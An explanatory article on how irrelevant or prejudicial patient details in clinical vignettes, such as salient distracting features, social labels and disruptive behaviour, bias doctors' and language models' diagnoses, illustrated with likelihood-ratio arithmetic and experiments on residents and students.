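# Non-essential personal details in clinical vignettes and how they bias doctors and language models

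## What makes a detail in a case description non-essential?

A clinical vignette is a short written description of a patient, usually a paragraph or two, that ends with a question about the diagnosis, the urgency or the next step. Medical schools teach with vignettes, licensing boards use them in exams, and researchers use them to study how doctors reason. Recently, researchers have also given them to language models, AI systems like the one behind ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and answer in words. Besides symptoms and test results, many vignettes mention the patient's job, marriage, habits, sex life or manners. Experiments have found that such details can change both doctors' and models' answers even when they should not. To call this a bias, one must first show that the detail should have made no difference, and how relevant it sounds is a poor guide to that.

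### The parts of a vignette and its uses

The parts of a clinical vignette follow a fairly standard order. The NBME, the American board that helps write the US medical licensing exam, gives question writers a template that starts with age and gender, followed by the place of care, the main symptom and how long it has lasted, the history, the physical examination, the test results and any treatment so far (NBME, 2021). Most of the personal details are in the history, which includes past illnesses, illness in the family and the social or "psychosocial" history. The social history can cover work, living arrangements, tobacco, alcohol, drugs and sex.

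Exam writers deliberately allow some irrelevant material. NBME warns against too much "window dressing" (material the reader does not need) or too many "red herrings" (information meant to mislead), but it also counts picking out the findings that matter as part of the skill being tested. Candidates differ a good deal in that skill. The licensing exam once carried three forms of the same question about kidney disease in children: a bare question, a short vignette and a longer one. Among the top fifth of candidates, 98 or 99% answered each form correctly, while among the bottom fifth the figure fell from 90% on the bare question to 82% on the short vignette and 66% on the longer one. The longer vignette described the signs of fluid in the child's abdomen, where the short one had used the medical name, and added a pulse and a breathing rate, but it included nothing meant to mislead.

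Vignettes appeal to researchers because every doctor judges an identical case, which is impossible in a real clinic, as *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* points out. The method is older than its medical use. *Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries* quotes a 1978 definition by Alexander and Becker, who described a vignette as a short description of a person or social situation that refers precisely to the factors thought to drive people's judgements.

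Doctors' answers to vignettes may not match how they treat real patients. *Vignette Research Methodology* describes work by Peabody and colleagues, who measured quality of care using actors posing as patients and found that vignettes matched this standard more closely than reviews of medical charts did. But *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites growing evidence that doctors do less for real patients than they say they would do for imaginary ones. Vignettes probably measure what doctors know and conclude better than what they do in practice, so they are mostly sufficient for studying how a stray remark affects a doctor's judgement.

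### Essential to which question?

A detail in a case description is non-essential if, given everything else in the case, it should not change the answer to the question being asked about the patient. If it should change the answer, it is essential. The same detail can therefore be essential to one question and non-essential to another. For example, a penicillin allergy is not evidence for or against pneumonia, but it may determine which antibiotic the patient gets.

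The NBME guide shows how one vignette can serve several questions. A detail may matter more for one question than for another. In one vignette, a 47-year-old woman who takes an oral contraceptive is short of breath and has one swollen, painful calf the day after a ten-hour flight. An examiner can ask for the diagnosis (a blood clot), the next test, the treatment or the mechanism. The contraceptive raises the risk of clots, but few doctors would need it to suspect one, given her calf and the flight. It matters more for treatment, because somebody has to decide whether she should keep taking it. Another of the guide's patients, a 15-year-old boy, has twice gone into severe shock after bee stings and sometimes forgets to carry his adrenaline injector. His forgetfulness has no bearing on whether he is allergic, but it counts against any plan that relies on him carrying the injector. The correct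 answer is a course of desensitization, though that might well be right even for a boy who never forgot.

A patient's occupation can be non-essential even when a disease is named after it. In the guide's example, a 30-year-old man who works as a farmer has wheezing and breathlessness. The most likely diagnosis is still asthma, not farmer's lung.

The same applies to social labels, meaning words that place a patient in a group. In one of NBME's examples, a two-year-old girl has swollen hands and an enlarged spleen, and her family identifies as African American. The answer is sickle cell disease, and the family's ancestry helps a reader reach it. In another, a 25-year-old man who identifies as African American and has known sickle cell disease comes to an emergency department with severe back pain, five days after a visit that ended in a short opioid prescription. Here the label doesn't help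 with the diagnosis, which the case already gives, and next to a mention of opioids it invites a stereotype about drug seeking. USMLE (2019), the programme that runs the licensing exam, made a similar distinction between patient characteristics that contribute to a diagnosis and those that lead to wrong conclusions when it announced a review of all its questions for bias.

A prejudicial detail is a fact or phrase likely to lower a reader's opinion of the patient, and it can still be essential. One exam question in the NBME guide describes a man whose gonorrhoea returns a week after he finishes penicillin, although the bacteria are still sensitive to the drug. His partner has a clear urethral culture but also an anal fissure. The correct answer is that the partner has reinfected him, and a reader can hardly reach it without thinking about what kind of sex the couple have. If an editor removed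 the details about the partner out of tact, the question would be unanswerable. A single verb can also be prejudicial. The NBME tells writers to avoid saying that a patient "claims" to drink one beer a night, and to either report the amount or say directly that his account is contradictory.

### Putting a number on it

For questions of diagnosis there is an exact version of the definition. Call the disease H, the detail D and the rest of the case E. The likelihood ratio of the detail is

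P(D | H, E) / P(D | not H, E)

In words, it is how much more probable the detail is in patients who have the disease than in patients who do not, among patients who are otherwise like this one. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds of H after reading D = odds of H before × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the odds of H, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, which makes D non-diagnostic for H. *Likelihood ratios* describes how clinicians who use this method start with a probability based on the history and examination, convert it to odds, multiply by the ratio, and convert the result back to a probability.

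In practice, a detail can be non-essential even if its ratio is not exactly 1. Haasenritter, Stanze and colleagues (2012), in *Does the patient with chest pain have a coronary heart disease*, pooled 172 studies of patients with chest pain and treated ratios between 0.5 and 2 as rarely important. Their results also show that whether a detail is essential depends heavily on the disease being considered.

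| Detail in a patient with chest pain | Ratio for stable coronary disease | Ratio for heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Known coronary disease | 3.59 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes | 2.16 | 1.18 |
| Smoking | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Obesity | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Pain spreading to right arm or shoulder | 1.42 | 4.43 |

Known coronary disease is strong evidence that a patient's recurring chest pain comes from narrowed arteries, but it is almost no evidence that today's pain is a heart attack. Obesity reveals almost nothing about the cause of the pain, though many readers would take it as a mark against the patient and a sign of a heart problem. Its ratio for heart attack comes from only two small studies, but the ratio for all forms of coronary disease, based on twelve studies and nearly 10,000 patients, is still only 1.06.

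Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, and the symptoms leave the doctor at a 20% chance of heart attack, or odds of 1 to 4. That starting figure is realistic. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* (Dezman, Mattu and Body, 2017) includes a British group of 804 such patients, 18.6% of whom were having a heart attack. The notes add that the patient is recently divorced and anxious. If that description fits patients with and without heart attacks equally well, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20%. A reader who thinks "probably panic" may in effect treat the description as half as common among heart attack patients as among other patients. The ratio is then 0.5, the odds fall to 1 to 8, and the chance falls to about 11%. Haasenritter and colleagues found a ratio of 0.47 for palpitations, which do count against a heart attack, so this reader has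 given the divorce and anxiety roughly the same weight as palpitations.

For anxiety, a ratio of 1 is a fair working assumption. *The prevalence of non-cardiac chest pain (NCCP) using emergency department (ED) data* reports similar rates of anxiety in people with diagnosed heart disease and in people whose chest pain has some other cause. Anxiety is also common during heart attacks and related emergencies. *The Mental Health–Acute Coronary Syndrome Continuum* cites a large Korean study in which nearly a quarter of patients in hospital with these conditions had anxiety severe enough to count as a case. There is some evidence against the assumption in *Extent of Coronary Stenosis and Anxiety Symptoms among Patients Undergoing Coronary Angiography*, where the more anxious patients had less narrowing of the arteries. However, other researchers have found no such link, and narrowed arteries are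 not the same as a current heart attack.

Divorce, if it has any effect, raises the estimated probability of coronary disease. *Changing associations of coronary heart disease incidence with current partnership status* found that, among men aged 35 to 64, the disease was most common in those divorced for three years or more. *Divorce and Severity of Coronary Artery Disease* linked divorce to severe disease in women but not in men. Neither study measured how much divorce changes the estimate for a patient already in the emergency department with chest pain. The ratio of 1 is therefore an assumption, but it is reasonable and has much more support than a ratio of 0.5.

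Clinicians do sometimes lower their estimates by that much. Liberati, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions*, review an experiment in which nurses read about a man with a possible heart attack. Nurses who read the plain version put the chance of a heart attack at 50.6% on average. The average was 49.5% when his drug list included a medicine for anxiety, and 35% when it included medicines that implied psychosis. The drop from 50.6% to 35% is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.53. The anxiety version, which is closer to the worked example, barely changed the estimate. People with mental health conditions have 1.4 to 2 times the usual risk of obesity, diabetes and cardiovascular disease, so it is hard to justify the lower estimate for the patient with implied psychosis.

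It is less clear whether a drop from 20% to 11% changes what happens to the patient. Dezman and colleagues say a risk below 1% is generally acceptable for this group of emergencies, and 11% is far above that. A doctor who stuck to the arithmetic would order the same heart tracing and blood test at either figure, and it would take five such reductions in a row to bring 20% below 1%. But few people work through a case that way, and the lower figure could still affect who waits longest or how thoroughly doctors investigate after a first normal test.

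The "given E" in the formula matters because the same facts can be strong evidence in one patient and nearly useless in another, even when only the patient's age differs. Dezman and colleagues describe a study of 10,806 emergency patients that looked at the classic risk factors for heart disease, such as smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure. In patients under 40, having more than four of them multiplied the odds of an acute heart problem by 7.39, while in patients over 65, having four or more multiplied the odds by only 1.09.

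Findings also overlap. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* uses the example of a knee that is painful, swollen and red. In several kinds of arthritis, these are all signs of the same inflammation, so a reader who gives each one its full weight counts the same evidence more than once. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* makes the general point that knowing how a patient's temperature and a lab test each relate to infection is usually not enough to say what the two mean together. A detail that looks informative in a table can therefore add nothing in a particular case, because other details already provide the same information.

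By this standard, exam writers are sometimes too quick to call a detail dispensable. NBME suggests that a patient's African American identity may not be needed in a case of suspected sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Its guide says the disease is four times as common in people of African ancestry but still affects only about 10 in 10,000. A low overall rate doesn't make the ratio 1, however, and a real difference between groups could still shift this patient's chance of sarcoidosis, which is already far above the population's because she has a cough, chest pain and swollen glands at the root of both lungs. There may be good reasons to leave the label out of an exam, but they concern fairness and good question writing rather than diagnosis.

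The formula is also limited because it compares a single disease with all the alternatives combined. Anxiety might be non-diagnostic for a heart attack, leaving its probability unchanged, but still make panic disorder more likely and a pulled muscle less likely.

### The lawyer with abdominal pain

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) includes one of its test cases in full. Two internal medicine specialists wrote it based on a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis, and the reader has to name the most likely disease.

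A 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He blames stress from losing clients and from his divorce two years ago, but this explains little. Stress might have something to do with his drinking, but the case description mentions the drinking directly a few lines later, so the divorce adds no information about that either.

Five years ago he had an operation for prostate cancer, and nobody has checked recently whether the cancer has come back. Two years ago he was treated for a duodenal ulcer. Another ulcer is a plausible alternative diagnosis, because ulcers recur, they hurt in that part of the abdomen, and a bleeding one could explain the low haemoglobin in his blood tests.

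The next details are the ones a tactful editor would cut first. The patient occasionally visits prostitutes, and he was impotent the last time. He has smoked forty cigarettes a day for many years and has drunk a great deal. The description then includes a minor negative finding, that no particular food disagrees with him.

He has spider naevi (small clusters of widened blood vessels in the skin) on his chest. His abdomen is slightly swollen, his liver is large enough to feel and has an irregular surface, his ankles are a little puffy, and his testicles have shrunk greatly. Blood tests show anaemia and raised liver enzymes and bilirubin. The diagnosis is cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver.

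Heavy drinking is one of the most common causes of cirrhosis, the correct diagnosis, so the patient's alcohol use is essential however badly it reflects on him. His impotence is the most embarrassing detail in the case, but it is also a symptom of the disease. Cirrhosis upsets the balance of sex hormones, which is known to cause impotence, shrunken testicles and spider naevi. The symptom is ambiguous, however, because he has also had prostate surgery, which often causes impotence. The wording suggests that the problem is new, which weakly favours cirrhosis over an operation five years ago.

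The visits to prostitutes are harder to classify. They add little to answering the question posed once a reader knows about the drinking and the state of the liver. They may matter in working out what caused the cirrhosis or which blood tests to order next, because hepatitis B spreads through sex and can cause cirrhosis. Many doctors, though, would test for viral hepatitis in any new case of cirrhosis. For either question, the doctor needs to know about the sexual exposure and the recent impotence, but the description could leave out the word "prostitutes".

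That leaves the prostate cancer, which is the planted distraction. Researchers call such a fact a salient distracting feature because it draws attention by strongly suggesting one disease but has nothing to do with the patient's actual problem. The term goes back at least to *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes*, and when Al Essa and colleagues gave the case to medical students, the judges counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error due to the distraction. The cancer does have some diagnostic value. A man with treated cancer and no recent follow-up has some chance of a recurrence, and tumours can make a liver feel irregular, so the likelihood ratio for recurrence is above 1. But a recurrence would not explain the spider naevi, while cirrhosis explains them and nearly everything else. The best answer is the same with or without the cancer, which makes it non-essential here. It would be essential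 if the question were what follow-up he needs over the next year.

A reader who judged these details by how they sound, and cut the unflattering ones, would lose the drinking and the impotence, which are useful clues. The reader would also keep a respectable-sounding piece of medical history that points to the wrong disease.

### Isolating one detail with paired vignettes

A close reading of a case can show that a detail should not change the answer, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it does. Researchers usually use paired vignettes, which are two or more versions of a case that differ only in the detail being tested. They randomly assign the versions to readers, so any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the detail.

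Medical records can rarely support that inference. Liberati and colleagues found 37 studies that properly compared people with and without mental health conditions. In 29 of them, people with such conditions were more likely to have a physical illness missed or found late. Only 15 of the 37 studies could distinguish between doctors overlooking something and patients coming in late. In a vignette, the patient always arrives at the same moment with the same complaint, so the patient's behaviour cannot explain a difference in diagnosis.

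In the heart attack experiment, each nurse read a single version. Al Essa and colleagues had each student diagnose twelve different cases: four with no distraction, four with it at the beginning and four with it at the end. The version of each case varied between groups of students. No student read two versions of the same case, which matters because a student who did might remember the first or guess the experiment's purpose. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, draw on similarly designed experiments, in which doctors in training read either a neutral or a disruptive version of the same patient's case. They ran each vignette through ChatGPT 50 times because a language model can answer the same text differently from one run to the next, so a single pair of answers might differ by chance.

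Making two versions of a case differ only in the detail is a little harder than it sounds. Adding a sentence also makes the case longer, which is one reason Al Essa and colleagues measured reading time per word. Readers also infer things that aren't stated. When they read that a man is divorced, some will picture him living alone or drinking, so the experiment measures the effect of those assumptions together with that of the word "divorced".

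Different answers to two versions of a vignette show bias only if the detail that changed is non-essential. If the detail is essential, the answers should differ, and a reader who gives the same answer to both has made a mistake. Researchers therefore need independent grounds for saying what the right answer is. Al Essa and colleagues had them, because each of their patients had a confirmed diagnosis that stayed the same in every version. The nurses gave a probability, which has no answer key, so calling their drop from 50.6% to 35% a bias requires an argument based on what doctors know about heart disease in people with psychosis.

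## Why do suggestive but irrelevant facts lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis?

In several experiments, doctors and medical students who read a case with a salient distracting feature, like the lawyer's old prostate cancer, often diagnosed the disease that feature suggested. The harm is clearest when the feature comes early in a difficult case. Researchers are less sure how the feature misleads readers. They may stop thinking too soon, or they may weigh two diagnoses and pick the wrong one. Knowing how similar diseases differ seems to protect doctors better than taking more time does.

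### Tracing errors back to a feature

Doctors often misdiagnose patients even though they know enough to get the answer right. Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, suggested that a conspicuous fact can make a doctor recall the pattern of the wrong disease. Their example is a patient with an overactive thyroid who complains of weak limbs and has taken pravastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle. The doctor immediately thinks of the drug's side effect, and will miss the thyroid problem if they consider nothing else.

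To test the idea, they went back to an earlier experiment with 34 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 50 medical students in Rotterdam. Each participant had diagnosed four cases quickly, hurrying to leave time for a word puzzle, and four by structured reflection. Reflection meant writing down a first diagnosis, listing the findings for and against it, doing the same for the alternatives and then choosing. Five senior internists marked the answers without knowing which method had produced them. They also listed the distracting features in each case and the wrong diagnoses each feature might trigger.

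When the residents worked quickly, 53 of their 136 diagnoses were entirely wrong, and 29 of those 53 matched a distracting feature. When they reflected, the errors that matched a distracting feature fell from 29 to 16, and correct diagnoses rose from 58 to 71. Reflection barely helped the students, who made 47 of these errors out of 200 diagnoses when they hurried and 43 when they reflected. The students had not yet started their clinical placements, and Mamede and colleagues thought they knew too little to recognise the findings that suggested a different diagnosis.

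However, the internists identified the distractions afterwards, and nobody diagnosed the same cases without them, so the residents might have found those cases hard anyway.

### Adding the feature on purpose

*Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes* dealt with this problem by using three versions of each case: one without a distracting feature, one with the feature at the beginning and one with it near the end. Each of 72 residents diagnosed six simple and six complex cases, with as many simple cases as complex ones in each version.

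One of the patients had stomach cancer. Schmidt and colleagues describe distracting versions of the case in which the patient also smokes, has long taken NSAIDs (anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen) for osteoarthritis, and has a father who had a stomach ulcer. These facts all suggest a peptic ulcer, and some residents diagnosed one.

Al Essa and colleagues later gave cases from the Dutch experiments to 58 students in the United Arab Emirates who had not begun their clinical training. The table shows the results for both groups, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

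| Measure | No distracting feature | Feature at the beginning | Feature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' accuracy, all cases | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Residents' accuracy, complex cases | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Students' accuracy | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Students' errors matching the feature | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Students' reading time, seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |

An early feature lowered the residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points overall and by 25 points on complex cases. *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes* reports that a late feature had no effect, but the overall figures, which Schmidt and colleagues published when they compared the residents with ChatGPT, show a drop of 10 points. Because each resident had as many simple cases as complex ones, the two sets of figures together imply an accuracy on simple cases of about 0.65 with no feature, 0.60 with an early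 one and 0.52 with a late one. There is no obvious reason why a late feature should do more harm than an early one in a simple case, so chance or a difference in scoring may be responsible.

The students did badly even without a distracting feature, although the markers gave half a point for partly correct answers such as "liver abnormality" for cirrhosis. According to the paper's table, their accuracy fell by 59% when the distracting feature came early and by 38% when it came late. The difference between early and late was not statistically significant, so the evidence that order affects accuracy comes mainly from the residents' complex cases.

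The students' wrong answers show that the extra text steered them towards one particular disease. A longer, messier case might lower accuracy by itself, but it would not have this effect. With an early feature, the errors that matched it rose from 0.13 to 0.33, or by about 156%. The paper gives the increase as around 60%, which is apparently the difference divided by the higher figure instead of the lower one.

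### Premature closure or competition between diagnoses

Al Essa and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the distracting fact leads readers to the wrong answer. One possibility is premature closure, in which the reader accepts an early diagnosis and gives later findings too little attention. Another is competition, in which the reader weighs two or more diagnoses against each other and chooses the wrong one. Premature closure should shorten the time spent on a case, while competition should lengthen it.

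The students saw the history, physical examination and laboratory tests on separate screens and went through them at their own pace while the software timed them. With an early distraction they spent 11% less time per word than without one, which would be about 87 seconds instead of 98 for a 200-word case. With a late distraction they spent 6% less, which was not a significant difference.

The time per word fell by 10% on the history screen and by 16% on the examination screen. This is roughly what we would expect from premature closure, since a reader who has already settled on an ulcer has less reason to study the examination. The time per word could also fall because each screen takes a fixed time to click through, which a longer text spreads over more words. But that would not explain the larger drop on the examination screen if the distraction was in the history, as in the lawyer's case,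 because it added no words to the examination. The time on laboratory tests also fell by 11%, though not significantly.

Even so, shorter reading times don't prove premature closure. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have kept reading but looked mainly for support for their first idea, which is confirmation bias and could also save time. The paper compares average times between versions but doesn't report whether the shorter readings were the ones that ended in the wrong diagnosis.

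The students were also told to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and they read that "the first impression is often correct". These instructions were the same for all three versions, so they alone cannot explain the difference between versions. But they could easily have made it larger, since a false first impression is more likely to mislead someone who has just been told to trust first impressions.

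Residents seem to slow down when a case contains a distracting detail. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, gave 68 residents at two Dutch hospitals three cases with an early distracting feature and three without. The residents took longer over the distracting cases and were less confident in their answers. Patient Safety Solutions' *Diagnostic Error* (2014) reports that distracting features also lengthened diagnosis in the experiment with 72 residents. The extra text may explain some of the added time, but it doesn't obviously explain the lower confidence.

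A difference in knowledge is more likely than a difference in diseases to explain why students sped up and residents slowed down. BioSino's *The influence of specific disease knowledge on physicians susceptibility to bias*, a trial record that appears to describe the experiment with 68 residents, lists six diseases, and the students had cases of all six. Competition needs at least two plausible diagnoses, and a student who can solve only about a quarter of the plain cases often won't think of a second one. A resident who thinks of both an ulcer and a cancer can hesitate between them. Both mechanisms may therefore be real, with premature closure more common in hurried beginners and competition more common in doctors who know more. This is still a guess, because no one has yet given the same readers these cases both with and without the instruction to hurry.

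The residents' lower confidence when the distraction was present also fits poorly with one part of the premature closure account. Al Essa and colleagues argue that closure results from doctors' confidence in an early, biased diagnosis, but they did not measure the students' confidence.

### Is it a mistake to use the distracting fact?

NSAIDs cause ulcers, so it seems unfair to blame a doctor for suspecting one in a patient who takes them. *Contextual factors in the activation of first diagnostic hypotheses* describes the use of such facts as a normal part of expert diagnosis. It calls them "enabling conditions" and includes age, sex and the risks that come from work, behaviour and heredity. The experiment with residents also used patients chosen so that the obvious inference fails. In an ordinary clinic, plenty of people with the same history have ulcers, and the habit that misled the residents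 would often help them. The fall from 0.54 to 0.39 therefore measures only the harm the habit does when it misleads.

This is a good reason to suspect an ulcer, but it is not enough to justify the final diagnosis, which also depends on the rest of the case. Suppose that ulcers start out three times as likely as stomach cancer in patients with this complaint. The NSAIDs, the smoking and the father's ulcer together multiply the odds of an ulcer by 4. The remaining findings are 20 times as probable in cancer as in an ulcer. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for any likelihood ratio:

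odds of ulcer against cancer = 3 × 4 ÷ 20 = 0.6

If those are the only two possibilities, the chance of cancer is about 63%. Without the distracting facts, the odds against cancer would be 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15, and the chance of cancer would be 87%. A careful doctor should therefore be less sure of cancer after reading about the NSAIDs, but should still diagnose it.

A doctor who gives the remaining findings too little weight might treat them as only 10 times as probable in cancer as in an ulcer. Without the distracting facts, this doctor still puts cancer at 77% and gets the case right. With them, the odds of an ulcer become 3 × 4 ÷ 10, or 1.2, and the doctor diagnoses an ulcer. The doctor underweights the remaining findings in both cases, but this changes the diagnosis only when the distracting facts are present.

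The effect of order is stronger evidence that doctors make a reasoning error. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a doctor who weighed everything correctly would reach the same diagnosis whether the NSAIDs came first or last. But with the same facts, the residents' accuracy on complex cases was 0.18 when the feature came at the beginning and 0.36 when it came at the end. Some of these errors may be excusable in a written exercise, because readers expect writers to put important things first and so could treat the order as evidence. Order is a poor guide in a clinic, where patients often start with whatever worries them most.

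Something similar seems to happen with real patients. AHRQ PSNet's *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023) summarises a study of people with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. When the first triage note mentioned the heart failure, doctors were less likely to test for a clot in the lungs, or slower to do so, than when the note left it out. All the patients had the condition, so the difference was whether the doctor read about it at the start. The study was not randomised, however, and nurses may have mentioned heart failure more often when the patient's breathlessness looked typical of it.

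Doctors can also become more certain of a first diagnosis without much reason. In one experiment in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, doctors became more certain of a non-serious initial diagnosis as they received more information, even though that information had minimal diagnostic value. The experiment was meant to test the influence of suggested diagnoses, but these had no detectable effect.

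In the Patient Safety Solutions article, a neurologist describes making this kind of mistake about himself. He began to limp, and one thigh was thinner than the other. His father had died of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscle. Up to a tenth of cases may run in families, so he was right to ask a colleague for a test. But he also told the colleague which muscles would probably twitch, because by then he was looking for signs of ALS. The test was normal. X-rays then showed arthritis in both hips and a patch of bone in the thigh muscle, which he attributed to an old lacrosse injury. The patch was exactly where he felt the pain, so he blamed it for the limp. A surgeon told him that the hip was causing all his symptoms. He remained sceptical for a while, and the hip replacement that cured him came a couple of years later than it could have.

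### Knowledge that protects against the error

If doctors err because they give contrary findings too little weight, those who know what such findings mean should err less often. A week before the 68 residents saw their cases, Mamede and colleagues tested how well each resident knew the findings that distinguish each of the six diseases from others that look like it. Residents with more and less of this knowledge did about equally well on the plain cases, but on the distracting cases, those with more knowledge gave the suggested wrong diagnosis less often. The two groups took about the same time and were about equally confident, so the more knowledgeable residents didn't avoid the error by thinking longer.

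Similar evidence comes from experiments on availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, for instance because the doctor has just seen a similar patient. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) showed 62 residents cases of certain diseases, then gave them new cases that looked similar but had other causes. Afterwards, the residents had at most two seconds to decide whether each of a series of findings belonged to a given disease. Those who scored lower on the findings that distinguish the diseases from similar ones had wrongly given the earlier diagnosis an average of 0.97 times in four cases, compared with 0.35 times for those who scored higher. The two groups had similar years of practice and experience of the diseases.

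Both groups also took longer on cases that resembled the earlier ones, averaging 79.4 seconds against 75.6 for cases that did not. The text was identical whether or not the resident had seen a similar case, so extra words cannot explain the delay. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that residents notice a conflict and hesitate.

Doctors who know more about a disease may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the best way to test the effect of that knowledge is to teach it to some doctors and not others. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, did this with 91 residents in Brazil. Half the residents, chosen at random, studied diseases that cause jaundice, and the others studied diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. For two hours, they compared the possible diagnoses for each case, listed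 the findings that would distinguish them, and checked their lists against experts' lists. A week later they saw a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease and then diagnosed new cases, some of which resembled the first.

On the cases that resembled the one they had just seen, residents who had studied that group of diseases scored 0.40 and the others scored 0.24. On the remaining cases, residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.41 and the others scored 0.36, a difference that could easily be chance. The teaching therefore helped mainly when there was a bias to resist. General practice in reasoning cannot explain the result, because everyone had done the same exercise in careful comparison on different diseases.

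This trial is the strongest evidence that knowledge protects doctors, although it tested a misleading earlier patient rather than a misleading fact within the case. Availability bias is also hard to induce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a failed attempt to do so in residents. The attempt may have failed because the cases had so many plausible causes that they prompted careful analysis. For distracting features, the evidence on knowledge comes from comparing doctors who already differed in what they knew, and from the students in Rotterdam who gained nothing from reflection.

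### Facts that suggest nothing

A non-essential detail can also affect a judgement without suggesting another disease. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes the usual finding that people become less sure of a conclusion when someone adds worthless or weak evidence to strong evidence for it. Researchers have found the effect in legal and social reasoning, among other areas.

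A likely explanation is that people average the evidence when they should combine it. Suppose a strong finding alone puts the chance of a disease at 90%, and an irrelevant fact alone would leave it at 50%. The irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance should stay at 90%, but a person who averages the two gets 70%. In the lawyer's case, the remark that no particular food disagrees with him doesn't suggest another disease, but averaging it in could make a reader a little less sure of cirrhosis.

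Facts with no diagnostic value can make a diagnosis seem more likely rather than less. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) added findings to a case that were typical of one disease but didn't help distinguish it from the alternatives. The 55 residents should have ignored these findings, but their odds of diagnosing that disease rose by a factor of 2.83, probably because the patient now looked more like a textbook case.

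## Do a patient's behaviour, habits and social position change doctors' decisions?

A patient's behaviour, habits and social position can change doctors' decisions. Residents diagnosed the same diseases less accurately when the patient was rude or helpless, and they chose less intensive pain treatment for a man whose notes described him in disparaging terms. The results for mental illness, body weight, race and sex are more mixed, and news reports greatly exaggerated one famous effect. Unlike a salient distracting feature, most of these details don't suggest a particular wrong disease, so their harm needs a different explanation.

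### Rude, demanding and helpless patients

In *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?* (2017), Schmidt, van Gog and colleagues gave 63 family medicine residents six cases, each with a neutral and a disruptive version. According to Medical Xpress' *'Difficult' patients increase doctors' misdiagnosis risk regardless of case complexity* (2016), one disruptive patient was aggressive, another questioned the doctor's competence and another was utterly helpless. The residents wrote a diagnosis as quickly as they could, then reread the case and listed the evidence for and against their diagnosis.

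The doctors' average accuracy was 0.64 for neutral patients and 0.54 for disruptive ones. They liked the disruptive patients less but spent about as long on them as on the neutral ones. Reflection raised overall accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68 but did not make up for the effect of the behaviour.

Most of the harm seems to have come from the three harder cases: an overactive thyroid, appendicitis and pancreatitis caused by alcohol. Medical Xpress reports that disruptive behaviour raised the risk of misdiagnosis by 42% in complex cases and 6% in simple ones. These percentages could refer to an increase in errors or a decrease in correct answers. Combined with the overall averages, the first reading implies that accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points on complex cases and 2 on simple ones, and the second implies about 14 and 6. But according to the article's headline, the effect held regardless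 of complexity, so the difference between simple and complex cases may have been due to chance.

In *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (2016), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues had 74 internal medicine residents diagnose eight cases, four with a disruptive patient and four with a neutral one, and recall each case afterwards.

| Measure | Neutral patients | Disruptive patients |
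|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Clinical findings recalled | 32.5% | 29.8% |
| Behaviours recalled | 17.9% | 25.5% |

Again, the residents spent a similar amount of time on both kinds of patient. Mamede and colleagues concluded that coping with the behaviour takes up mental resources that doctors need for the clinical findings.

The recall figures fit this explanation but only weakly support it. The residents remembered about a twelfth fewer clinical findings but made about a fifth fewer correct diagnoses. Forgetting a single finding can be enough to miss a diagnosis, so the small loss might still matter. But the residents took the recall test after diagnosing, and people remember a case better once they have made sense of it. The wrong diagnoses could therefore have caused the poorer memory, rather than the other way around.

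Other experiments suggest that a demand on attention does not by itself make diagnoses less accurate. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes three experiments in which researchers interrupted people partway through a case, and none found an effect on accuracy. In one, residents had to solve word puzzles and anagrams, and they scored 0.88 with interruptions and 0.91 without. A patient's rudeness may be harder to put aside than an anagram because it is mixed in with the symptoms. Residents may also try less hard for patients they dislike, but then they would probably have hurried with those patients, and they did not.

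In *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, 25 physicians watched filmed consultations with added complications, such as an emotionally volatile patient or one who spoke little English. The physicians often dismissed the volatility as unimportant. They were more likely to miss key information when a film combined two complications, which suggests a limit to how much a doctor can handle at once.

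The behaviour may have been relevant to the diagnosis in some cases. Brain inflammation, one of the six diseases in the first experiment, can make people aggressive, and an overactive thyroid can make them irritable. But a doctor who noticed that connection would have been more likely to reach the right diagnosis, so the connection can hardly explain why accuracy fell.

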